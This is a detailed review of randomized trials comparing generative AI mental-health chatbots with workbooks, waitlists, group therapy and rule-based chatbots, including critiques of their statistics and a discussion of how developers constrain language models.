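*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic Care, an app from the London company Limbic, with a digital workbook. The researchers recruited 540 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All had raised scores for anxiety or depression, and none were in therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to the workbook for six weeks, then excluded nine workbook users who had been exposed to both.

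Both groups could choose a course on low mood, worry or sleep. For each course, the app and the workbook had the same lessons and CBT exercises in the same order. The workbook presented them as text and pictures with blank boxes to fill in. In the app, an LLM led the user through each exercise in conversation. App users could also chat freely about their feelings or start a "guided session", in which the chatbot explored a problem with them and then recommended an exercise. Separate software screened messages in both directions for signs of crisis and unsuitable replies.

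People used the app much more than the workbook. They opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. About 10% of the workbook group printed their copy, and the software couldn't track printed copies, but this can hardly explain so large a gap. By the sixth week, average use had fallen to five minutes for the app and half a minute for the workbook. The researchers paid participants for completing weekly surveys, not for using either product, so the difference in use reflects a real preference.

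The app did not reduce symptoms more than the workbook did. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, although the workbook group started about a point higher and so had more room to improve. Sleep and everyday functioning didn't differ between the groups either.

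The trial was large enough for a finding of no difference to be informative. The paper's confidence intervals for weekly change imply that the app's true effect on depression over six weeks could be anywhere from 0.3 points worse than the workbook's to 0.9 points better. For anxiety, the range is from about 0.7 points worse to 0.4 better. Even 0.9 points on the PHQ-9 is less than 0.2 standard deviations in this sample, so any advantage the app had on depression was very small. The team originally planned a non-inferiority trial and later switched to an ordinary test for differences, but the intervals are informative under either plan.

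Rates of adverse events were also similar. In the weekly surveys, 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one new physical or mental health problem, whatever its cause, and none of the events was serious. Only one of the 190 events in the app group came with a complaint about the app, from a user who said it hadn't relieved their stress at work. The trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so it doesn't show how the app performs with the users for whom a bad reply would matter most.

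McFadyen and colleagues expected the app's extra use to bring extra relief, but it didn't, and they deserve credit for publishing a result unfavorable to their company. The company also built the workbook, but the result can't be explained by any suspicion that it made the workbook dull, since a dull workbook should have made the app look better.

### Why the guided sessions prove little

After finding no overall difference, the researchers looked at which app users had done better. The more guided sessions people completed, the faster their anxiety fell and their everyday functioning improved. The 94 people who tried guided sessions also improved more in functioning than 90 people who had used the workbook at least a little, though not in anxiety or depression. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that guided sessions may be the app's most effective part.

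However, users chose whether to try guided sessions, and those who did probably differ from those who didn't. Suppose that 40 of 100 app users are highly motivated and will improve by 4 points whatever they use, while the other 60 will improve by 1.5. If only the motivated users try guided sessions, the sessions will appear to add 2.5 points of improvement even if they have no effect. Comparing guided-session users with workbook users doesn't remove the problem, because a workbook user needed only five minutes of viewing and six pages to qualify, which is much easier than completing a session with a chatbot.

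The researchers also ran 16 tests, one for each combination of four app features and four outcomes. Two were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. They describe these analyses as exploratory and rightly recommend a trial that randomizes people to have the feature or not.

A second exploratory result has the same flaw. In both groups, people who spent more time with their materials improved faster, and McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the materials worked. But the trial itself contains a better test of that idea. Random assignment made one group spend almost four times as long on the same CBT course as the other, and the extra time brought no extra relief. It seems more likely that people who were going to improve anyway also used their materials more. (Time with a chatbot and time with a workbook may not be equivalent, of course. An exercise can take longer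 in conversation than on paper.)

Limbic's data show how misleading self-selection can be, although the paper doesn't make this point. To decide how many people the trial needed, the researchers looked at 240 patients in therapy with England's health service. Those who chose to install the app improved by 0.8 GAD-7 points more than those who never logged in. That advantage disappeared when the trial assigned people at random and compared the app with a workbook.

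### The Douyin companion

A Chinese trial had more participants than either of these but is much harder to trust. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of an AI agent trained on a large language model (LLM)*, tested a chatbot on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Counselors and other experts wrote example replies to fine-tune the chatbot and then ranked its own replies, and further training favored the kinds of reply they ranked highest. Dartmouth called its Therabot trial the first of its kind, although Zhao, Qian and colleagues had posted their results a year before the Therabot paper. Dartmouth's claim is arguably still right, because the Douyin chatbot offered emotional companionship and did not claim to be therapy.

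The participants were 18 to 25 years old and had at least mild symptoms. Staff assigned 429 to the chatbot and 436 to a waitlist for four weeks, alternating between the two as they reached each person, starting with the chatbot. This isn't random assignment, though the paper calls it that, because anyone who knows which group comes next can influence who joins it, for example by choosing when to phone a keen volunteer.

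A bigger problem is that chatbot users could fill in the second questionnaire only if they had chatted for more than five minutes on at least eight of the first 14 days. A similar rule applied to the third questionnaire, but people on the waitlist had no such requirement. The analysis was missing 37% of the chatbot group, compared with 11% of the waitlist, and across both groups the missing people had been more depressed at the start. The analysis of the remaining 657 people therefore compared persistent chatbot users with nearly everyone on the waitlist.

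Even with this advantage, the chatbot's effect was very small. Among chatbot users, PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.7 points and GAD-7 scores by 0.8, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 on the waitlist. The differences were roughly 0.1 standard deviations and barely reached statistical significance.

The paper also concludes that the chatbot reduced depression within two weeks. By then, average scores had fallen slightly more on the waitlist (0.27 points) than with the chatbot (0.14). The significant result presumably comes from the statistical adjustment, which included how much each person had chatted, in words and days. Since nobody on the waitlist could chat, this adjustment makes the comparison between the groups very hard to interpret.

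*Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) reviewed five studies of generative apps for young people, including this one. It found that the published version of this study met two of five quality criteria, and that none of the studies had measured harm systematically.

Low starting scores may explain part of the weak effect, but not all of it. Douyin participants averaged about 10 on the PHQ-9 at the start, the same as Limbic's, so their scores could have fallen by more than 0.7 points. Companionship without exercises may do little for depression. Payment may also have attracted people who didn't much want help. Participants earned 2 yuan for each day they chatted, and more than half of those who met the target said the money had kept them going.

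### Newer comparisons

Researchers have begun to compare conversational AI with other treatments as well as with waiting lists. In a trial Shoshani and colleagues published in April 2026, distressed university students responded better to a conversational AI agent than to in-person group therapy, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The improvements were modest, according to Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, and the trial did not fully assess whether the agent changed students' use of other health care.

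This appears to be the most impressive result for any chatbot so far, since group therapy is an established treatment with a human therapist. But students can open an app in bed, while a group meets at a fixed time and requires them to talk in front of strangers. If some students dislike the group or find it hard to attend, the app could produce better results even if the LLM's conversations are no better than a therapist's. A university would still have a good reason to choose the app.

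Two smaller trials used general-purpose models. *Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a counseling chatbot built by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the fine-tuning that Therabot needed. In a two-week trial with 202 people, its users' depression and anxiety fell significantly. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

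Long-term evidence is scarce. The longest of the Therabot, Limbic and Douyin trials lasted eight weeks. Depression often returns after months, so these trials can't show whether a chatbot produces lasting recovery or temporary improvement. All three also relied on questionnaires that participants filled in themselves, without interviews by clinicians who didn't know which group each participant was in.

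### What would a placebo chatbot be?

People given a therapy chatbot get CBT exercises, reminders, replies at any hour, and the hope that a new technology will help. People on a waitlist get none of these. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of such trials, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn that a control that offers so little can inflate the apparent benefit. They expect the problem to be worse with LLMs than with older apps, because fluent and seemingly empathic replies may raise users' expectations.

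Waiting may even make people feel worse. In the Douyin trial's waitlist group, positive mood fell significantly over the four weeks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who had joined out of curiosity about the AI were disappointed at having to wait for it. Any such disappointment would increase the chatbot's measured advantage over the waitlist.

Drug researchers deal with expectations by giving the control group a placebo that looks like the drug. Druart and colleagues distinguish the placebo response, which is all the change that follows a placebo, including recovery that would have occurred anyway, from the placebo effect, which is only the part caused by expectation and similar mechanisms. A waitlist accounts for ordinary recovery but not for expectation. To account for both, a control may need the chatbot's look, notifications and back-and-forth conversation, without whatever is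 supposed to produce the benefit.

It is hard to decide which part of a therapy chatbot is the active ingredient. If the benefit comes from the CBT exercises, a fair placebo might be the same LLM chatting pleasantly about films. But many therapists regard feeling understood as part of the treatment. On their view, the film chatbot is also a weak treatment, and comparing a therapy chatbot with it would hide some of the benefit that both provide. Druart and colleagues also warn about underestimating the benefit in this way. ChatGPT is an even less convincing placebo, since many people already use it for emotional support.

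The choice of control can't be neutral, because what counts as a placebo depends on a theory of how therapy works. Druart and colleagues sensibly plan to judge whether each control suits its trial's question, rather than rank all controls on a single scale from bad to good. By that standard, a waitlist is a suitable control for testing whether a chatbot is better than no treatment. Jacobson estimates that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, and for someone who can't get an appointment, the realistic alternative to Therabot may well be nothing. The waitlist result is relevant to that person, but it doesn't show whether the generated conversation was what helped.

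### Is a workbook a treatment?

The PHQ-9 results of the three main trials look like this:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Weeks | Fall with chatbot | Fall in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 4 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Therabot | Waitlist | 8 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Douyin companion | Waitlist | 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

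Generative chatbots may be better than nothing but no better than a workbook, which is the pattern in trials of psychotherapy and other digital programs. The Therabot and Limbic Care trials don't establish this, because they differed in much more than their control groups. Therabot's users with depression started at about 15.5 points and Limbic's at about 10. Therabot also sent prompts every day, and its users spent six hours with it, while Limbic's spent one. Any of these differences could have made Therabot more effective, so it might also have helped more than a workbook.

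Defenders of generative chatbots can also object that a workbook is a treatment. CBT without a therapist can relieve depression, and McFadyen and colleagues based their workbook on materials that England's health service gives to patients. If the workbook helped, a tie means the chatbot helped just as much, which would be a respectable result for an app that people can use without supervision.

The weak point of this objection is that the average participant viewed the workbook for only 16 minutes over six weeks, which is unlikely to have helped much. Much of the improvement in both groups was probably ordinary recovery. McFadyen and colleagues argue against this explanation because scores fell further than they usually do on a waitlist, but waitlists vary too much to support that argument. Depression scores fell by 0.3 points on Douyin's waitlist and by 2.6 on Therabot's, which is almost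 exactly the fall among Limbic's users. Even this comparison is imprecise, because people on Therabot's waitlist had more severe symptoms and so more room to recover.

Turning the same CBT course into a generated conversation made people use it more, but didn't noticeably improve their symptoms compared with the workbook. This is true whether both the app and the workbook worked or neither did. The finding is limited to one app, people who mostly had moderate symptoms, and about an hour of use. It is still the cleanest evidence so far on what generation adds to a fixed set of exercises, because the exercises were the same in both groups.

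A trial with three groups could show both how much people recover on their own and whether a chatbot matches an established treatment. Epistemonikos' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Intervention and Individual Psychological Counseling on Emotional Distress* (2025) lists a planned trial that would randomize 222 young adults to the chatbot Emohaa, a human counselor or a waitlist, and follow them for a month after treatment. With 74 people in each group, it should be able to detect a benefit over waiting as large as Therabot's. It could easily miss a difference between the chatbot and the counselor, because the true effect would have to be about 0.46 or more for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

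## What happened when people were randomized between the two designs?

Very few researchers have randomly assigned people to a rule-based or a generative version of the same chatbot. Woebot Health ran the cleanest such trial in 2023. The two groups were equally satisfied and felt equally close to the chatbot, but the trial didn't measure depression or anxiety. A Chinese trial of the chatbot Emohaa did measure symptoms and found no clear gain from adding a generative chatbot to a rule-based one. Other trials have been very short or small, or dealt with happiness, exercise and diet instead of mental illness.

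### Two versions of Woebot

Campellone and colleagues gave 81 US adults a generative version of Woebot and 79 a rule-based version, each for two weeks. An outside research company recruited the participants in October 2023, and the last finished in November. Participants didn't need to have symptoms, but the trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

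Both versions had the same small set of features. Woebot asked how the user felt and why. If the mood was bad, it described the problem back to the user, asked whether the description was right, and led them through one CBT exercise for challenging a negative thought. If the mood was good, it asked for three things they were grateful for. The generative version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, for everything except the gratitude journal, which ran on a smaller model. Since the rest of the app was the same, any difference between the groups should come from the generative models or from chance.

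In the generative version, two classifiers, rules in the prompt, a commercial content filter and a final check of the output stood between users and the LLM. The first classifier, which brought up helplines when a message expressed an intent to harm oneself or others, ran in both versions. It flagged at least one message from 20 of 81 generative users and 13 of 78 rule-based users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because both groups got the same response to flagged messages, the trial couldn't compare how the two designs handle a crisis.

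The second classifier, used only in the generative version, kept users on topic. Woebot Health had trained it on questions and answers from internal testing, labeled "on topic" or "off topic". It was supposed to accept a typo such as "maybr" or a request for an example. Users who strayed got a nudge back to the exercise. If the LLM couldn't answer a message, it was instructed to write "Sorry, let's try again" and repeat its request.

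All these layers were active throughout, so nobody knows which mattered or how the LLM would have behaved without them. Campellone and colleagues suggest a study that removes the layers one at a time.

| Outcome | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot after 3 days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
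| Problems correctly reflected | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

(The paper labels the final bond score "Week 8", presumably a misprint in a trial that lasted two weeks.)

### Better understood, but no closer

The two versions of Woebot differed most in how often they described a user's problem correctly. Users judged whether the description was correct, and staff only counted their answers. The rule-based version described nearly one in three problems incorrectly, while the generative version was almost always right.

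The generative version had an easier task, though, because an LLM can reword what the user has just typed, while a rule-based chatbot has to match the problem to something its writers prepared. In an example from the paper, a user writes that the day was stressful and that they are depressed. Woebot replies that the day sounds difficult and that the stress has left them feeling down, then asks if that is right, and the user answers, "Pretty much." Agreeing with a paraphrase of one's own words is weak evidence of having been understood. Even so, the gap is far too large to dismiss, and being misunderstood was one of the main complaints about Woebot in the 2017 trial.

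Bond scores were the same in both groups. Du and colleagues think inflexible replies get in the way of a working alliance, which would lead one to expect a stronger bond among people who feel understood. A likely reason for the equal scores is that users could correct Woebot's wrong guesses. The trial, with about 80 people in each group, was also too small to rule out a modest difference in bond, of up to a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

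The rule-based group had more sessions and more exchanges. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version was more efficient because it understood people in fewer messages. Misunderstandings may have added messages in the rule-based version, but they don't explain why its users came back for two more sessions on average. Perhaps they liked it slightly more. In a simple test, both differences would be just past the usual threshold for significance. The paper sensibly reports no such tests, because the researchers hadn't planned a trial large enough for them.

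### Four odd replies out of 2,207

Neither group had a serious adverse event or any adverse event that the researchers attributed to the app. After the trial, pairs of staff members read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

Staff still disliked four of the replies that passed. Three were in Spanish, all sent to one user in one session after the user typed a Spanish word such as "bien". The paper's discussion calls these a "guardrail break", although its results count no failures. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they were hungover. In an attempt at sympathy, the LLM replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

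That reply passed because it wasn't advice, a diagnosis, an insult or off topic. It would still be an awful thing to send to someone with a drinking problem, and Woebot Health had a separate program for those people. The 100% success rate means that the LLM's replies followed the four rules. That was worth establishing in 2023, when many developers doubted that an LLM could do it. It doesn't mean that the replies were good or harmless to the people who got them. The absence of recorded problems among 81 screened adults also doesn't rule out rare harms.

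All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health at the time. The company paid for the trial and had an obvious interest in finding that its own guardrails worked. Outsiders can't easily check the reviewers' tally because the company keeps the data confidential. But the authors did publish the hangover reply, which someone intent on flattering the product would have left out.

The more basic problem is that the trial measured users' satisfaction with Woebot, not their symptoms. A user can like a chatbot, use it daily and remain just as depressed. In the Limbic Care trial, people used the generative app much more than the workbook but did not improve more. Equal satisfaction in the Woebot trial therefore doesn't show whether either design reduced symptoms more than the other.

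### Could participants tell which version they had?

At the end, 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, compared with 34% of the rule-based group. Generative users appear to have worked out which version they had despite the blinding, while rule-based users were misled.

If participants had to choose between two answers, however, the figures mean something quite different. The 34% of rule-based users who guessed right leave 66% who guessed wrong, and a wrong guess in that group means "generative". So 66 of every 100 people in each group believed they had the generative version. Their guesses had nothing to do with what they had actually used, which is the best result blinding can produce. (This depends on the wording of the question, which the paper doesn't give. If "don't know" was an option, some of the missing 66% may have chosen it.)

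On the two-answer reading, participants' hopes about AI should have raised both groups' scores equally, a strength that almost no other chatbot trial has.

But good blinding also suggests that the two versions differed little in ways users could notice. The LLM wrote short replies at fixed points in a short exercise, and software steered users back whenever they strayed from it. If users couldn't tell its replies from prewritten ones, similar bond scores are not surprising. The trial is fair evidence that replacing prewritten text with LLM replies inside a structured app changes little in two weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about an LLM that can hold a long conversation on any topic.

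### Emohaa and the extra chatbot

Sabour, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A chatbot for mental health support*, tested Emohaa, a pair of chatbots on the Chinese platform WeChat. One is rule-based and teaches CBT through fixed choices, guided diary writing and short scenarios about irrational thoughts. The other is generative and lets people talk about whatever is troubling them. It picks a strategy, such as affirming or suggesting something, and then writes a reply that fits. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* identifies the generative chatbot's model as EVA2.0, which is tiny by current standards, with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

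For three weeks, 72 adults in the trial used the CBT chatbot alone, 70 used both the CBT chatbot and the generative one, and 105 waited for a mindfulness course. Everyone with the CBT chatbot was supposed to do an exercise and a diary entry every day. People with both chatbots also had to chat with the generative one for at least five turns a day. No group used the generative chatbot alone. Sabour and colleagues considered a direct comparison inappropriate because generative models still struggled to stay fluent and coherent.

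These are the changes in average scores over the three weeks. For every outcome except positive mood, a fall is an improvement.

| Outcome | CBT chatbot alone | Both chatbots | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −1.2 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Negative mood | −2.3 | −2.2 | +1.6 |
| Positive mood | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Insomnia | −1.9 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

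The three groups differed significantly on depression, negative mood and insomnia, and both chatbot groups did better than the control group on each. About 40% of the advantage on depression came from the control group getting worse. Anxiety fell in all three groups, and neither anxiety nor positive mood differed significantly between them.

The first two columns give the comparison relevant to the two designs. Sabour and colleagues found no significant difference between them on any outcome at the end of the three weeks. Depression improved by 0.3 points more in the group with both chatbots. Based on the paper's test statistics, the true effect of adding the generative chatbot could be anywhere from about 1.4 points worse to 2 points better, so the trial doesn't settle whether adding it helps. The same group did 2 points worse on positive mood. The paper reports P = .94 for that comparison,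 which is very hard to reconcile with a difference that large, so the test may have compared something other than the changes in mood.

Participants were also mildly depressed on average, not moderately depressed as the paper says. The paper reports an average PHQ-9 score of 16.4, but the researchers scored each of the nine answers from 1 to 4 instead of from 0 to 3, which adds 9 points to everyone's total. On the usual scale, the average was 7.4.

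Missing data are a bigger problem. Only 54% of participants gave any answers at the end. The main analysis used everyone else's starting scores as their final scores, in effect assuming that they hadn't changed. This tends to shrink any difference between groups, including between the two chatbot groups. Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the data were missing purely at random and took the result (P < .001) as a sign that they were, but a P value that low is evidence that they weren't.

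Sabour and colleagues see one benefit of the generative chatbot. Three weeks after the trial, insomnia was back to its old level in people who had used only the CBT chatbot, but had kept improving in people who had used both chatbots (P = .043). They suggest that venting about emotional problems may improve sleep in the long run. But by then only 16 people from the first group and 27 from the second were still responding, and insomnia was one of five outcomes. During the trial, sleep had improved more with the CBT chatbot alone. Sabour and colleagues write that too few people remained to conclude that the generative chatbot is better.

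Even if the group with both chatbots had clearly done better, the reason would have been unclear, because they got a second kind of support and an extra daily task as well as a second kind of software. A scripted chatbot that offered sympathy for ten minutes a day might have helped just as much. The extra task could also have done harm, for example if people who were tired of chatting skipped their CBT exercises. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* lists the trial as a comparison of Emohaa with a rule-based chatbot and a waitlist, which greatly overstates how directly the trial compared the two designs.

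Participants averaged seven chats with the generative chatbot, a third of what the researchers had asked for. Staff checked every three days and found that 3 of 34 people had been sending the same message repeatedly to meet their quota. Ten users complained that the chatbot's conversation was rigid, which is the usual complaint about rule-based chatbots, and eight that its replies were irrelevant. It could process only 128 words at a time, so it often lost information people had given earlier in the conversation. An LLM from 2026 would presumably avoid much of the rigidity, so the Emohaa trial is weak evidence for or against current models.

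### Happiness, walking and diet

Several other experiments addressed similar questions, but not in people being treated for depression or anxiety. *Investigating the Key Success Factors of Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention* (2024) reports three randomized trials with 326 people in total. The chatbots delivered positive psychology exercises, which aim to make people happier. They were either "retrieval-based" (the paper's term for a kind of rule-based chatbot) or built on a GPT model. The paper concludes that the exercises worked, and that they worked better with personal recommendations, immediate feedback and dialogue that adapts over several turns. It recommends generative chatbots as more natural, though harder to control.

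This is the most favorable result for the generative design in any of these trials. But a rule-based chatbot can also recommend exercises based on a user's answers, so part of the benefit may not need an LLM. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) notes that the participants came from the general population and had no mental disorders. It adds that the researchers had trouble controlling the LLM in complex exchanges and proposed a hybrid of the two designs.

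*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots that use therapy techniques to encourage exercise. In the first experiment, 43 people each talked to four chatbots, in varying order, during one 30-minute online session. One chatbot followed a script written by health psychologists, one was GPT-4o with only a short instruction and a topic, and two were versions of GPT-4o that followed the script but generated their own wording. Participants rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

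They found the free-running GPT-4o more empathic than the rule-based chatbot (2.99 against 2.53, P = .04). The two didn't differ significantly on the other seven qualities, including motivation to change and working alliance. The better of the script-following LLMs did significantly better than the rule-based chatbot on five of the eight qualities, including motivation (3.42 against 2.86), but not on working alliance.

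A few minutes with each chatbot can show which one makes a better first impression, but not which one helps. People who try four chatbots in a row will also almost certainly notice the differences. Content can easily change along with the design, too. The rule-based chatbot asked 99% of the psychologists' questions, while the free-running LLM asked 13%. If one of them had made people walk more, the questions might have been the reason.

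In their second experiment, 21 people used a rule-based chatbot for five days and a script-guided LLM for another five, in varying order. Again they rated the LLMs as more empathic. Average daily steps rose with the LLMs and fell with the rule-based chatbot. That would be a real change in behavior, but the paper only graphs the averages, without a statistical test, and step counts vary a lot between weekdays and weekends. Average motivation was almost identical at the end, at 4.07 with the rule-based chatbot and 4.13 and 4.14 with the two LLMs, although motivation rose more with the LLMs in the paper's statistical model. Carryover is also a risk, since someone inspired to walk in the first week may keep walking in the second, whichever chatbot they are using by then.

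Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran a longer diet trial. For seven weeks, 26 people used a rule-based chatbot that commented on their food diaries, 27 used the same chatbot with an LLM rewording its messages, and 28 had the rewording plus an LLM that counseled them about problems such as eating under stress. Before the trial, 20 crowd workers compared the original and reworded messages. They preferred the reworded version 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time.

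None of this carried over into the trial. Li and colleagues found little or no effect on diet, emotional well-being or engagement. Only one of their 18 comparisons of how well people kept to their calorie and nutrient goals was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. It was between the two groups with an LLM.

The comparison between the original and the reworded messages isolates the effect of generation better than any other in these trials, because the LLM changed only the wording. But with 27 people per group, an effect had to be about 0.76 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and rewording is unlikely to have an effect that large. The researchers also paid participants and reminded them to use the chatbot at least five times a week, which left little room for a difference in engagement. The trial does show that people's preference for generated text is a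 poor guide to whether it helps them, and the Woebot result suggests the same.

*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections for Increasing Readiness to Quit* (2023) tested four versions of a chatbot on 349 smokers but did not randomize them between versions. The first version only asked questions, and the later ones also composed reflections on the answers. The researchers built and tested the versions one after another, with a new group of smokers each time. Smokers who sign up in January, after making New Year's resolutions, may differ from those who sign up in June.

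The main trials of 2026 have compared generative chatbots with alternatives such as a workbook, group therapy or ChatGPT, rather than with rule-based chatbots. These choices are reasonable because few companies still want to build a rule-based chatbot, and patients deciding what to use care more about how an app compares with a therapist or with no treatment.

### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could settle the question with a large but otherwise fairly ordinary trial. Both groups would have at least moderate depression and get the same CBT exercises in the same order, in an app with the same appearance, reminders and crisis classifier. People would write every reply in advance for one version, and an LLM would compose the replies in the other. The rule-based version would have to work well, because beating a chatbot that gets stuck in loops would prove little. The LLM would need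 enough freedom to make the conversations noticeably different, which the LLM in the Woebot trial probably lacked.

The main outcome would be depression after about eight weeks, with a follow-up some months later. Interviewers who didn't know which version each person had used could check the questionnaire results. At the end, participants would say which version they thought they had used, with "don't know" as an option.

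The hardest choice is whether to fix contact time. If everyone does three 20-minute sessions a week, any difference in symptoms must come from the conversations themselves. But one of the main ways generation might help is by making conversations better, so that people use the chatbot more, and fixed sessions prevent that. If people use the app as they like, the trial tests the whole product but can't separate the effect of better conversations from that of longer ones. Equal time seems the better choice for a first trial, since extra time by itself brought no extra relief in the Limbic Care trial.

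The required size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. A plausible choice is 0.2 standard deviations, or about 1 point on the PHQ-9. For a test at the usual 5% threshold with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the calculation is:

People per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

The 1.960 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people, about 1,570 per group. Even if Woebot's trial had measured symptoms, it was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.44 or more.

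The figure of 393 per group counts only people who complete the final questionnaire. If 10% drop out, each group has to start with 437. With Emohaa's dropout rate, each would have to start with about 725, and the result would still be open to doubt because recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that dropout causes. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce the required number of completers by a quarter, to 295 per group, if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5.

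A non-inferiority trial would also need 393 people per group to show that a rule-based chatbot is at most 0.2 standard deviations worse than a generative one, if the two are in fact equal.

A third group, given a workbook or put on a waitlist, would be worth the expense. Without it, a tie between the two chatbots could mean that both worked or that neither did. Three groups of 437 come to 1,311 people, fewer than the 1,489 students in the Canadian trial of the rule-based chatbot Minder.

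## Does it matter how tightly a language model is constrained?

Woebot Health gave its LLM so little freedom that users may not have noticed it was there, whereas anyone can use ChatGPT to discuss almost anything. Most generative chatbots in trials fall between these two extremes, so two chatbots that are both called generative can work very differently. Tighter control should keep a chatbot closer to a proven treatment, but it may also remove the flexibility that was the reason for using an LLM.

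Clinicians who read transcripts have rated an LLM with added structure as a more skilled therapist than the same LLM without it. No trial has yet shown whether the added skill helps users recover, and the one that comes closest to testing this was too small to settle the question.

### How developers constrain a model

The easiest way to constrain a language model is to write instructions into the prompt. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed example. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o and offers a single session of behavioral activation, a treatment in which depressed people plan activities that may lift their mood. The prompt divides the session into seven phases and gives each one a goal, conditions for moving on, and examples of good and bad dialogue. It also limits replies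 to 30 words, and it repeats the format rules at the end because LLMs tend to drift from their instructions in long conversations.

Clinicians helped turn the script of an older rule-based chatbot, Cady, into this prompt. In early tests, giving the LLM more freedom made it follow the treatment less closely and reply inconsistently. The team therefore made it go through the phases in a fixed order, much like a script, though the LLM still generated the wording.

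Instructions don't always help. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how LLMs handle high-risk mental health conversations, compared 61 model setups with and without a therapy prompt. The prompt raised the scores of 24 and lowered the scores of 37. Scores rose by 0.11 points on average, but they would have fallen slightly without one small model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, which gained 17.9 points. The largest gains were in weaker models, perhaps because stronger ones already did most of what the prompt asked.

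Fine-tuning, which was used for Therabot, changes the model itself. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training for CBT skill and safety, after which experts' average ratings of CBT skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on the paper's scale. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults who used a model that the company Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, although the paper classes 57% of the users as non-responding. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement the model caused.

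Fine-tuning a language model on a script can constrain it less tightly than using software to control each step. Sun and colleagues tested both methods by giving GPT-4o the same exercise-counseling scripts. The fine-tuned version asked 70% of the psychologists' questions. The other version asked 96%, with software leading it through the script branch by branch and offering only the permitted next steps. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to follow the script but doesn't prevent it from deviating.

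Full scripts may not be necessary either. In their later experiment with 21 people, Sun and colleagues tried a chatbot for which psychologists supplied only the topics, key questions and some optional advice. It needed less than 40% of the written material that a fully scripted chatbot did and got similar ratings, but 21 people are far too few to show that the two are equally good.

With retrieval, software searches a library of vetted passages for those that match the user's message and adds them to the LLM's prompt. For the student who failed an exam and feels useless, it might find a clinician's page on all-or-nothing thinking, which the LLM would then rephrase. This makes invented facts less likely, but the LLM can still apply a good page to the wrong person. *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) describes a system that combines retrieval with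 a structured dialogue and fixed rules for risky messages.

Other software can also steer the LLM during the conversation. Guardrails such as Woebot's mostly block or redirect messages, but a steering program can choose the next step. It might classify the student's message as a distorted thought and prompt the LLM to switch from sympathizing to an exercise.

Developers often combine several of these methods, so chatbots can't be ranked on a single scale from loosely to tightly constrained. For example, a chatbot can have strict rules about suicide but none about how to run a session.

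### Keeping to the plan and fitting it to the person

Kuhlmeier and colleagues tested their chatbot on simulated patients before trying it on real ones. They used GPT-4o to play 48 young people with depression, and ten clinicians rated the sessions. The chatbot completed all seven phases every time. On a 14-part scale of how well a therapist delivers behavioral activation, it averaged 4.0 out of 6. It scored above 3, the score that counts as satisfactory for human therapists, on 13 of the 14 parts.

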